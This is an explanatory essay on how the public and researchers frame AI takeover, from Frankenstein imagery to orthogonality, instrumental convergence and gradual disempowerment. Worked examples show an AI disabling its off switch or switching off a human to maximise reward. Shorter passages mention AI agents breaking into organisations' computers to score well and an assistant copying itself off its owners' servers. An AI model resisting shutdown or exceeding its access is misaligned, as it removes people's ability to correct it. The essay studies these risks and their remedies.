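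The comparison with aircraft makes Hubinger's number sound firmer than it is. Aircraft engineers can estimate risks from test results and millions of past flights, whereas Hubinger gave a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Axios pointed out that people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That uncertainty is still worrying, since few passengers would board a plane if its safety chief were so unsure of the risk.

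### Frankenstein and the question of blame

The older images assign blame quite differently.

| Frame | Who is to blame | Remedy it suggests | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankenstein's creature | The maker | Stop building it, or build defences | Their own creation turns on them |
| Robot army | The machines, or whoever armed them | Win the war or ban the weapons | They are killed or conquered |
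| Person stepping on an ant | Nobody in particular | Don't create anything that powerful | They die as a side effect |
| New species | Nobody, if it simply evolved | Contain it or learn to live with it | They lose their place at the top |
| Robot overlords | Nobody, since it is a joke | Surrender and hope for favours | They are ruled |

J. D. Vance, the US vice president, complained on the *All-In* podcast that AI leaders were announcing that they had built Frankenstein and then proposing a "one-world governance structure" as the solution (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, September 16, 2026). "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he told them. He also wanted Anthropic to give other companies the tools to defend themselves against the hacking abilities of its newest models.

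In Mary Shelley's novel, Frankenstein is the scientist, and his creature turns on him after he abandons it. Vance used the name for the creature, as most people do, but kept the novel's emphasis on the maker's guilt. If the makers are guilty, their request for regulation can look like an attempt to shift responsibility. Vance accepted that Amodei was sincere, but in a clip that the journalist Rupar (2026) posted on September 14, he said that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit" like a Trojan horse.

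Taken literally, Vance's advice is close to what some of the industry's strongest critics want. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that Senator Bernie Sanders had told AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Sanders later proposed a legal ban on superintelligence, while Vance left the companies to decide whether to stop. Vance's approach runs into the problem Coxon described, that each company expects its rivals to continue. Both parties have struggled to settle on a remedy. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's demand, only one answered directly.

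Vance presented AI in several ways within about a month. On September 2, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026) reported a remark that made the technology sound almost demonic. Two weeks later, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quoted him as saying that Americans "should not be scared". By October, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (Vedomosti, 2026) reported that he was comparing both the excitement about AI and the attempts to regulate it to the authorities' response to COVID-19. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) called this a "half-skeptical act" that other Republicans could copy. It could also be ordinary ambivalence, since someone can find a technology sinister and still distrust plans to regulate it.

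### Robot armies, ants and new species

The robot army appears mostly in pictures and passing references. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, who later warned about human zoos. Douthat began *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) by asking when Skynet, the military computer network in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational. He also asked whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god" or be destroyed by their own creation. Within a few lines he had referred to a robot army, a god and a creation that destroys its maker, as in *Frankenstein*, and few readers would have noticed that these are different dangers.

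An article's illustration doesn't always match its argument. VentureBeat illustrated *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) appeared with a picture of an AI and a human reaching out to one another.

Treating AI as a weapon is a more serious version of the same frame. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026) showed that Fox News promoted its interview with Coxon under the words "ULTIMATE SUPER WEAPON". Coxon told the interviewer that the technology was "basically out of science fiction" and that countries had to cooperate because an arms race would be disastrous. The comparison suits his argument for cooperation, since weapons are a familiar subject for treaties. It doesn't fit his other warning, that self-improving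 AI systems could take over the world by themselves, because a weapon does nothing until someone uses it.

Coxon's remark about science fiction made him easy to dismiss. A few days later, Nate Soares argued in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) that people were not watching a science-fiction story. Soares had also appeared on Tucker Carlson's show. RT en Español, the Russian state broadcaster's Spanish service, reported in *Experto explica a Tucker Carlson por qué hay tanto empeño en crear* (2026) that he described superintelligent AIs that would do their own research, work out how to run robot factories and build better robots, but its account did not include a robot army.

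The ant comparison comes closest to what researchers mean by indifference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, used it in an interview to explain why a superintelligence could destroy people without wanting to. He said that builders who put up a skyscraper where ants used to live are "not trying to kill the ants" and just want the building. Newport quoted the example in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, but thought the interview contained sloppy thinking and hyperbole.

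The news anchor who told Soares about the ants in her kitchen poisons them because they are a nuisance, whereas the builders in Yudkowsky's example kill ants by accident while putting up a skyscraper. Ants could avoid the poison by staying out of the kitchen, but nothing they did would save them from the construction unless the builders cared about ants.

An obvious weakness of the comparison is that ants did not make humans and had no chance to influence what people would care about, whereas companies train their AI systems and can at least try to influence what those systems care about. The comparison could also easily mislead listeners into believing that AI would look down on them, because being called an ant is an insult. Yudkowsky's point is that the builders hardly think about the ants at all.

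Describing AI as a species is the framing most likely to suggest pets. Samuel Butler used it in 1863 when he called machines a new kingdom of life, and optimists use it too. In a 2024 talk, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposed thinking of AI as something like a new digital species, which he expected to become people's companion. But once people think of AI as a species, they can ask how a dominant species treats others, and they already know how humans treat livestock, zoo animals and pets.

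A column from May, *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* (2026), shows how far the idea of AI as an independent creature had spread before Coxon resigned. It described an era in which "the AI systems themselves are threats, not just humans". Such language may become accurate, but it can also hide the decisions companies are making now about what to train and when to release it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that organisations that describe AI in human terms may overstate its independence and obscure the human decisions behind it.

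### Overlords, hoaxes and marketing

The overlord joke comes from a 1994 episode of *The Simpsons* in which a newsreader wrongly believes that giant ants are about to conquer the Earth. He welcomes "our new insect overlords" on air and offers to help round up other humans to work in their sugar caves. When the quiz champion Ken Jennings lost to IBM's Watson computer on *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he adapted the line to welcome "our new computer overlords".

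The joke is about being ruled, and the speaker hopes to become a favourite, so it is closer to the pet fear than most of the serious warnings are. People can use it to mention the fear without saying whether they believe it. But someone who has only heard the idea as a joke may find it hard to take seriously when a researcher raises it.

President Trump rejected the warnings more directly, calling them a "hoax" on September 14 (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026). *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quoted his claim that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. He framed the danger as losing a race, which makes the people urging caution the villains.

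Franzen was also sceptical about extinction, but for other reasons. He argued that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value its existence, and that people could use other powerful AIs to fight back. He worried more about humans using AI to oppress and kill one another. He supported political action and cooperation between companies. He said he consistently voted Democratic but agreed with Trump about overreacting.

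Other critics suspected a sales pitch. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible public-relations blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from offering shares to the public. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* had already raised this suspicion in 2025. It called executives' alarm "perversely excellent marketing", because it implied that they were building a digital god, and useful lobbying, because it implied that only they could control it. Newport presented the warning as a threat in the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

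Coxon had expected this reaction. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we’re back to ‘AI killing us all’*. He said that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible to the press but expressed fear in private. He was resigning and leaving the industry altogether, which is some evidence that he was sincere. Hubinger's post is harder to interpret. Saying that your product could kill everyone may advertise its power, but admitting that you have no plan to prevent this seems unlikely to attract investors. Most voters seem to have believed the warnings. In a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

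A warning can be true whatever the motives or record of the people giving it. Shariatmadari's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) noted that history is full of failed predictions of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010. But it added that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and "a serial doom-monger, and still be right".

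### Three decades of newspaper coverage

Newspapers were writing about losing control of AI long before September 2026. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They collected every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed from a list. The list defined loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples.

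Fast and Horvitz then calculated what share of each year's AI articles raised each concern. By the end of the period, the share that raised loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Overall coverage of AI had also grown sharply since 2009. Even so, over the 30 years the *Times* published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

The increase started from a very low level. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, fewer than three for every hundred paragraphs, so a few articles could noticeably change the result for a single year. Because mentions were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers who read it had marked it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. Such errors would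 not create a rising trend unless they became more common over time, but they make the exact size of the increase uncertain.

Fast and Horvitz found that fear of losing control also became more common on the discussion site Reddit. They used their labelled paragraphs to train a program to recognise the fear, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Reddit users may have been discussing the same news stories as the *Times*, so the two trends may not be entirely independent.

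The press reports experts' warnings as news, so coverage is an imperfect guide to what the public thinks. One of the study's examples is a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that could lead to loss of human control. Horvitz had helped to start the trend he was measuring, because he had co-chaired a panel of AI researchers on that subject whose meeting made the front page that year.

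The robot army appears even earlier. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles, too few to measure trends. The summaries from the 1950s mostly linked robots with weapons, and one called the guided missile "the almost human robot of the skies". In those from the 1960s and 1970s, the robots were mostly in space.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the AI risks in news coverage from 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, cognitive risks and content-safety risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead only of environmental ones. The order was broadly similar across regions, possibly because news organisations share ideas about what is newsworthy or because technology companies influence coverage.

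That study appeared well before Coxon resigned, and attention to extinction seems to rise and fall. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled that more than 30,000 people had signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, but that everyone had then apparently moved on to everyday uses of AI, such as planning children's birthday parties. The subject was back in the headlines in September 2026, so a count from a quiet year could badly underestimate how much people were reading about it then.

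### Do frightening stories distract people from other harms?

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and fraud. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into two claims. The first is that talk of extinction has effects including more hype, more investment and a bigger role for technology executives, and the second is that these effects distract people from present harms.

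Both steps are open to challenge. The success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm, in which case the alarm did not cause the investment. More investment also need not reduce concern about present harms. But according to the analysis, some ways of talking about extinction could still distract people, particularly if they are very abstract, deal only with systems that don't exist yet, and explicitly play down present harms.

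The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from current harms in survey experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI, including some about catastrophic risk, and then asked about their concerns. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

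This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that people who read about extinction stop caring about fraud. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time and money are limited. A committee that spends a week on superintelligence cannot spend the same week on facial recognition, even if its members care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible. The experiments didn't test that. They also measured reactions to only a few headlines, whereas in September 2026 people saw the same warning for weeks, often with a political argument attached.

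Polling from that month gives a rougher idea of how a real wave of warnings can change attitudes. Franzen described a chart from Blue Rose Research, a polling firm aligned with the Democrats, in which 64% of about 2,300 people thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. A Bloomberg journalist said it showed attitudes shifting by a year's worth in a week. But the chart was dated September 9, only a day after Coxon's post, so something else may have caused much of the change. A policy institute had also accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI in an earlier survey.

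Frightening stories could also leave people worried but with no idea how to respond. Coxon's post presented a cause and a villain, but Forlini complained that it was another "doomsday AI post" that failed to tell the public what to do.

The opposite complaint is that ridicule makes a serious danger easy to dismiss. In October 2026, Gioino (2026) introduced Soares as an "AI kills all humans guy" in the headline of *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A reader may remember the eccentric who stopped saving for retirement and forget his argument. But the story might reach people who would never read an essay on AI safety, and Soares's decision to stop saving plainly shows that he believes what he is saying. Experiments like those of Hoes and Gilardi could test which effect is stronger by showing some people a mocking headline and others a neutral one about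 the same warning.

The influence of films is even harder to measure, because almost everyone has already seen some. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had not seen any of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also cites a survey in which 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. These figures show that people come across such stories, but not that the stories frighten them. People who already worry about robots may also be more likely to watch films about them. Researchers could assign people at random to watch *The Terminator* or something else, but most of the comparison group would have grown up with stories about killer robots too.

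## Do the technical arguments about losing control say AI will despise us?

The standard argument that people could lose control of advanced AI doesn't depend on the AI looking down on anyone. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, excerpted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Stuart Russell described the problem as people building machines that could make better decisions than they can, and giving those machines objectives to pursue. He contrasted this with films in which a humanoid robot becomes conscious and "decides to hate humans".

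The argument starts with the claim that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Machines with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as resources and continued operation. Nobody yet knows how to give a machine exactly the goal they intend. A very capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would therefore probably compete with people for resources and stop them from switching it off.

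### Intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first claim the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he writes that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and one of his examples is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. To illustrate the same point, Russell writes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

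Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about which goals are possible, so it doesn't show which ones AI systems are likely to have.

Bostrom argues that a machine could be superb at planning and still be unable to grasp moral truths or care about them. Many people assume instead that a wiser being would also be kinder, as Steve Wozniak did in 2015 when he decided that very intelligent machines would look after people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, call this supposed link between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism" and point out that it often fails even among humans.

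The argument that intelligence doesn't bring kindness also counts against the popular fear that it brings contempt. Bostrom suggests that an alien from an intelligent social species might resent free-riders or worry about its reputation, because evolution could have given it such motives. An artificial mind need not have those motives. Contempt involves ranking oneself against others, so a machine would have to care about rank before it could despise anyone.

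The economist Bryan Caplan is sceptical of the thesis but accepted part of it. When Eliezer Yudkowsky listed the argument's steps and asked which he denied, Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The second claim, instrumental convergence, grew out of work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) explains why with the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, copy itself, improve its own algorithms and resist any change to its goal.

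Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests urges that people struggle to resist. He noted that most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

These aims also depend on circumstances. Bostrom accepts that an agent might do better not to expand if it faced equally powerful rivals or had no efficient way of turning raw materials into something useful. He also says that people could not foresee exactly what a superintelligence would do, even if they could tell that it would seek resources.

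### Why the goal may come out wrong

Giving a machine exactly the right goal would largely avoid these problems, but Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, doubts that people can do it. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works for a board game, where the rules define winning, but in the wider world people leave out things they care about. Russell compares them to someone who gets three wishes from a genie and has to use the third to undo the first two.

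Bostrom gives the example of a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by paralysing their faces into permanent grins. Social media is a real but milder case. Russell argues that companies designed their software to maximise clicks, and it learned to do so by changing what users wanted.

A system can also learn a different goal in training from the one its makers rewarded, like the game-playing agent that went to the coin's old spot. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put this problem at the centre of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, nobody can know what a superintelligence would end up wanting. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food but produced a liking for sweetness. People now satisfy that liking with sweeteners that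 contain almost no energy.

The comparison shows that training for one thing can produce a desire for another. It may not show how badly AI training will go, since developers can examine a system and retrain it, whereas evolution had no plan and could not test its results. Yudkowsky and Soares think such checks will fail once a system is intelligent enough to see through them. They conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, even if it didn't hate or despise anyone.

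### Resources, shutdown and the gorilla problem

A superintelligence whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi could use any amount of computing hardware, along with the land, energy and materials needed to build and run it. People depend on the same resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote Yudkowsky's summary that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but could use your atoms for something else. People would presumably object to losing these resources, and the AI could correctly conclude that they were a threat to its plans.

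Such a conflict need not look like a war. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk argued that an AI with sufficiently advanced manufacturing technology would not need robot armies or blackmail, because it could rearrange matter to suit its goal. The chapter assumed a technology that nobody has built. Without it, an AI would have to rely on people for longer, which would give them more chances to notice and respond.

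Russell's gorilla problem describes people's position in such a conflict. You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell* explains that the ancestors of humans and gorillas separated about ten million years ago, and one branch became more intelligent. Gorillas' fate now depends on what humans choose to do. Russell asks why people would be in a better position if they created something much more intelligent than themselves.

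The gorilla comparison is about power, and it would still hold if every human loved gorillas. Few people despise gorillas, and many are fond of them. They are endangered largely because people want meat, timber, minerals and farmland. Some people also spend money protecting them, so dependence on a more intelligent species doesn't always end in extinction. But gorillas had no part in deciding which of them would get a protected forest.

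### A delivery system and its off switch

A small calculation shows how an AI system could resist shutdown without having any opinion of people. The system might earn one point for each delivery and try to earn as many points as it can. It expects to make 1,000 deliveries if it keeps running, but there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it makes any.

- If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 deliveries.
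- If it disables the switch, it can expect 1,000.

Disabling the switch is worth 100 deliveries. The calculation uses a number of deliveries and a probability, so the result doesn't depend on what the system thinks of humans or how intelligent the person at the switch is.

The example assumes that the system aims only to maximize its own total, plans ahead, and takes into account that people might switch it off. It also assumes that the system can disable the switch with certainty, without any loss or punishment. Changing these assumptions can reverse the result. If there were a 20% chance that people would catch the system tampering and shut it down for good, tampering would bring only 800 expected deliveries, fewer than leaving the switch alone. Designers could also deduct more than 100 points for tampering, although the system would then gain from finding a way to stay on that the penalty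 didn't cover.

Russell proposes a deeper change, giving the machine the goal of doing what people want but leaving it uncertain about what that is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the deliveries would harm people. People know whether this is the case, and will switch the system off only if it is. Each harmful delivery counts as minus one. Leaving the switch alone still gives an expected score of 900. Disabling it gives 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 800, because the system would make the harmful deliveries too. The system now does better by letting people switch it off.

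This version requires the system to trust people's judgement. If it believed that they pressed the switch at random one time in ten, leaving the switch alone would give 720 on average (nine-tenths of 800), and disabling it would give 800. A machine with a low opinion of human competence could therefore be less willing to obey. This comes closer to the popular fear than anything in the standard argument does, but it is still not contempt, since the machine could think people judge deliveries badly without thinking that they deserve less.

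### Are people projecting their own wish to rule?

Some prominent scientists think people imagine an AI takeover mainly because they project human traits onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. They argued that people connect intelligence with domination because humans are descended from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain status.

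Other intelligent animals suggest that intelligence doesn't have to come with a wish to dominate. LeCun and Zador note that female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight one another because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females don't seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they don't need a survival instinct or a wish to be in charge.

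The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the same charge more bluntly. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In a passage that Popular Science published as *We're told to fear robots*, he traced the fear partly to an old picture of nature as a ladder, with more intelligent beings above less intelligent ones.

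This is a strong criticism of the popular fear. Someone who believes a superior machine would naturally look down on people has probably taken the idea from human life, where rank and respect often go together. Machines in fiction, such as Radius in *R.U.R.*, often rebel for very human reasons. Evidence that a machine is intelligent doesn't show that it has any such motive.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a different version of the charge in a 2017 essay. He was responding to Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this machine resembled technology companies, which pursue growth and ignore the damage. In his view, executives had imagined a superintelligence and described unrestrained capitalism. His criticism was about the machine's single-mindedness, which is harder to dismiss as a film detail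 because the technical argument relies on it.

### The reply, and what critics say about it

Pinker, LeCun and Zador largely agree with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals. They disagree with him about whether a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake.

Russell answered LeCun and Zador in an online exchange, reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a simple mathematical model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. However small the risk of being switched off, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that the robot had "No hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in survival instinct. Omohundro, who had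 also heard the argument called anthropomorphic, replied that the same logic applies to committees, companies and bacteria.

So the reply refutes the claim that a machine can be dangerous only if it has a human-like urge to dominate. But most of LeCun's and Zador's answers were about whether real machines will behave like the coffee robot, and the reply doesn't show that they will.

LeCun's first answer was that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Most useful tasks do end. Bostrom had considered a similar case, a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, then build better equipment to make sure it had counted correctly. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the machine had no other use for its time and lost nothing by checking, it would never have a reason to stop. This seems an odd way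 for any real system to behave, but to rule it out, designers have to penalize the machine for continuing.

LeCun also thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared it to building a car without brakes. Russell replied that Facebook had already done something like it by maximising clicks on a platform that reached billions of people. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that several years earlier. Both had a point, since the company did choose a bad objective and later changed it. It could make the change because the software had no way to resist, and Russell fears that a more capable machine would have one.

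Zador questioned whether killing people would be the best plan. If the robot were not all-powerful, people might retaliate. If it were, it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch and leave them alone. Russell answered that a machine nobody can ever switch off is one of the outcomes researchers are trying to avoid. Zador's objection still suggests that even a machine that had taken control might have little reason to kill people, although a force field wouldn't settle a conflict over land or energy.

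The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance that people could fix the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Part of the dispute is therefore about how much risk to tolerate.

Another doubt concerns agency, the ability to make plans and carry them out. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) thinks Bostrom conflates the claim that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted humanity extinct with the claim that AI research is likely to produce such a superintelligence. Agar thinks Bostrom's thought experiments support only the first claim.

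Agar's example was IBM's Watson, which could identify Christchurch as a city in New Zealand but couldn't plan a trip there. He expected agency to arrive gradually, giving people time to make AI friendly. Companies now sell AI agents that book trips and work on software for hours, so the gap between answering questions and acting has narrowed a lot. That removes one reason to think machines can't act on goals, but because agency has arrived gradually, as he predicted, developers have also had practice in correcting the machines.

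It is still uncertain how closely a trained system would resemble the delivery example. The calculation assumes that the system wants points, but training with rewards strengthens whatever behaviour earned them. The system might instead learn habits, rules of thumb or a mixture of aims that don't form a single goal. LeCun argued that aims a machine adopts as a means to something else are much weaker than built-in ones. A system without a single goal might ignore its off switch, or it might protect the switch for reasons nobody predicted.

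Bostrom noted that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. Today's leading language models aren't copies of brains, but they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which could give them some human attitudes, including unpleasant ones. According to the technical argument, people could lose control of AI even if it had no contempt for them. That doesn't rule out contempt, and experiments are needed to find out whether present systems show any.

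### Losing influence without a revolt

The arguments so far involve a machine that acts against people's wishes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control even if every AI system did what its users asked. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill those roles better, the second reason disappears.

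Samuel Butler made nearly the same argument about machines in 1863. He expected them to treat people kindly for as long as they depended on human labour. Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to companies and states, and ask what happens when that dependence ends.

A company that insists on human decisions would lose business to one that lets AI make them faster. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. As AI replaced workers, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worst outcome of this process, in which people can't afford basic necessities. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems together rather than any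 single one.

Governments would face similar pressures. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that live on oil money, which need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. A government that taxed AI profits could be in the same position. It might also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines that don't. In culture, AI could supply patient friends, romantic partners and endless entertainment, until people had little part in shaping the ideas around them.

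Each loss could make the others harder to reverse. For example, if people lost their wages, the government could support them with money from AI companies. People would then depend on the government for their income at the same time as the government stopped depending on their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible results. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer and safer than they are now but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy in an economy that is officially booming. The first resembles life as a well-kept animal, but Kulveit and colleagues make a harsher comparison, to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

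This is the closest the technical literature comes to describing domestication. It resembles the treatise in *Erewhon*, whose writer expected most people to accept the change because it would be gradual and comfortable. But unlike a pet, which has an owner who chose it and may love it, people would depend on many companies, agencies and AI systems, none of which had decided to domesticate them.

The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that could slow it down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and react against losing their freedom. Fear of being replaced could change the outcome, much as a rumour about a bank can cause a run on it. The resulting conflict might come before the technology and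 could also be dangerous.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but think it would weaken, because a country that restricted AI could fall behind one that didn't, and because AI surveillance could stop protests before they began. Jedlička is right that this isn't inevitable. Most Americans tell pollsters that they want the government to keep AI under human control, so people are unlikely to give up everything without resisting. Their resistance would probably be most effective early, while a strike could still close a factory. But relative disempowerment might feel pleasant during those years, and people might object only after they had lost the means to do much about it.

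Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the change before it becomes obvious. Signs could include a falling share of income going to workers, more major business decisions made by AI, and laws too complex for people to follow. They propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing faster and more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. They also say nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

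These differences affect what people should watch for. A chatbot that calls humans vermin may be unable to harm them, while a courteous assistant could be copying itself to a server its owners don't control. Someone waiting for signs of scorn might ignore the assistant, and would have no reason to look at tax revenue.

| | Popular fear | Misaligned superintelligence | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
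| Motive | The AI thinks people are inferior and deserve less | The AI pursues a goal that gives people's interests no weight | Companies, governments and individuals follow their own incentives |
| Route | Machines rebel or take charge, then keep people or toy with them | The AI secures resources and prevents shutdown | People hand over work and decisions until institutions no longer need them |
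| Warning signs | Scornful talk, or boasts of superiority | Tampering with off switches, or gaining access that a task doesn't require | Workers' falling share of income, and laws that people can't follow |
| Remedy | Keep machines in their place, teach them respect, or destroy them as Butler urged | Build machines that defer to people about what they want, or don't build a superintelligence | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, stronger democracy and international agreements |

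## Do today's AI systems speak or act as if humans were inferior?

Today's AI systems sometimes generate statements that humans are inferior, but people helped produce many of the famous examples. Researchers have tested whether AI models favour AI over people, but the results are hard to interpret. When AI agents broke into real organisations' computers in 2026, investigators found that the agents were trying to complete tasks and get good scores. The investigators did not report contempt for humans as a motive.

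### An android's zoo and a chatbot's insult

The best-known robot remark about keeping people came from an android built to resemble the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick. In a 2011 episode of the American television programme *NOVA*, reporters asked it about a machine uprising. It called the questioner a friend and promised that even if it evolved into the Terminator, it would keep him "warm and safe in my people-zoo", according to Daily Dot's *Sci-fi author’s robotic clone plans to keep humans in a ‘people zoo’*.

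According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the company built the first version of the android in 2005 using thousands of pages of Dick's journals, letters and published writings. That version disappeared on a flight later that year, and the company made another in 2011. The robot drew on his novels for what it said, according to Electric Literature's *Philip K. Dick Robot Will “Keep You Warm and Safe”*.

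These accounts don't establish whether software assembled the zoo line from that material or a person wrote it in advance. Either way, the machine was designed to talk like a science-fiction writer, and its answer sounded like science fiction. The answer was also affectionate, so it suggests keeping humans as pets much more than it suggests contempt for them.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini sent a much nastier message to Vidhay Reddy, a student in Michigan who was using it for homework about how older adults manage their finances in retirement. Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) reports that the reply came when Reddy asked Gemini to verify a fact. The message addressed him as "human" and was openly contemptuous, as the headline of Windows Central's *You are a stain on the universe. Please die* shows.

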